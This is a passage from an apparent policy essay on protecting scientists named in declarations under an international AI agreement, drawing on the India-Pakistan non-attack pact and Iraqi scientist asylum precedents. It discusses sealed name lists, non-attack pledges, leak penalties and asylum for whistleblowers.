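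The state can also refuse to open an entry. Inspectors would learn something from the refusal, but not the name. To prevent this, the state could give custodians an encrypted copy of the list and split the key among them, so that they could open an entry despite its objections. A state that feared for its scientists would be least willing to do this, because a full copy of the list would then be outside its control.

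Seals can also become less secure over time. Philippe and colleagues note that researchers broke an older hash function, SHA-1, by producing two different documents with the same code. A state that could do this with a current function could prepare two versions of an entry and choose later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions and sealing the list again if doubts arise about any of them.

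These methods do not keep interviews secret. Colleagues may notice that an engineer has been away for an afternoon, and a foreign service that watches the inspectors can see whom they meet. No cryptographic method can hide the people on the list from their own government, since it wrote the list. Sealing the names may even help a government that intimidates its scientists, because fewer outsiders would know whom to ask about if one disappeared.

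### A pledge not to attack the people listed

Law might deter some attackers whom secrecy fails to stop. The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) is the closest precedent for a promise not to attack what the other side has declared. In it, the two governments promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying each other's nuclear installations. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms in *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) that the two countries exchange lists of the covered sites every 1 January. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts 35 exchanges in a row. The most recent came less than eight months after the two countries bombed each other in May 2025.

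The agreement has lasted, but it is hard to tell how much it has restrained either country. Both have nuclear weapons, and each would have had strong reasons to leave the other's reactors alone even without it. It also protects buildings, not the people who work in them. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2017) would extend it to large dams by changing the title and a few paragraphs. Adding people would be just as easy to draft, but no existing agreement seems to protect scientists on the basis that a state has declared them.

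Even efforts to protect buildings have made little progress. According to IAI, an Italian research institute, their protection still rests mainly on one article of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and talks on a broader agreement collapsed around 1990. Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* reports that Iran withdrew the draft IAEA resolution in September 2025 and postponed it for a year. Mayhew, in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, suggests voluntary political commitments while new law is out of reach. Two governments that had agreed to exchange personnel declarations could make such a commitment without waiting for other countries.

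India tells Pakistan which sites Pakistan has promised not to attack. Identifying protected people to the other side would create the danger that the promise is supposed to reduce. A sealed declaration could solve this. Each state would promise not to kill, threaten or coerce anyone on the other's list, without having read it. If someone killed an engineer, her government would open her entry and prove that it had declared her before she died. A state considering an attack on any AI engineer in the other country would have to assume that the promise covered her.

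A promise not to attack the people listed would need an exception for members of the armed forces, or governments would list their generals to protect them. It would not bind states outside the agreement or individuals acting on their own, and a member state could still kill someone in secret and deny it.

An agreement could also let a state stop declaring its people if another member attacked one of them. Iran has already done something similar without a treaty provision allowing it. After the June 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites and scientists, Iran passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA from 2 July, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026). A September understanding restored cooperation, but Iran later stopped carrying it out. Nuclear Engineering International quotes an Iranian complaint that good-faith cooperation had been "rewarded with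 assassinations of innocent scientists". A right to suspend declarations would give other members a reason not to attack, because they would lose their view of the programme. It would also give a state that was tired of inspections a reason to blame a foreign power for any unexplained death.

### Penalties for leaks and a home abroad

Some countries already punish people for revealing names. The United States made it a crime in 1982 for people with authorised access to secrets to reveal a covert intelligence officer's identity. Member states could pass similar laws for covered people and agree to prosecute inspectors who broke them, waiving immunity where necessary. The MIRI draft bans revealing the identities of whistleblowers and of their relatives and close associates who are at risk. One more sentence in the draft could extend that ban to everyone in a personnel declaration. The ban might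 deter a careless or resentful employee, but it is less likely to deter a foreign spy, who would already be breaking more serious laws.

Residence abroad is the only one of these measures that could protect people from their own government. It has several American precedents. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and the 1992 visas for former Soviet scientists.

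The attempt to do the same for Iraqis shows that such help can come too late. Two senators introduced a bill on 8 October 2002, a month before the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview scientists abroad, according to a letter on the website of the Institute for Science and International Security (2002). The Senate passed a later version, the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, which also covered engineers and technicians. The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* reports that it would have admitted up to 500 people, with their families, if they shared what they knew. But the Senate voted on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors had left Iraq. LegiList records no action after the bill was referred to a House subcommittee that May.

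An AI agreement could arrange protection for whistleblowers in advance. Under the MIRI draft, member states would offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues think that refugee law may need amending to make AI whistleblowing a ground for asylum. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Governments may also object to asylum, since a rival could use it to recruit their best engineers.

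The draft offers asylum only to people who report a violation or another grave danger, and to their families and close associates. It would give no right to asylum to an engineer whose government threatened her before an interview if she had seen nothing wrong at work.
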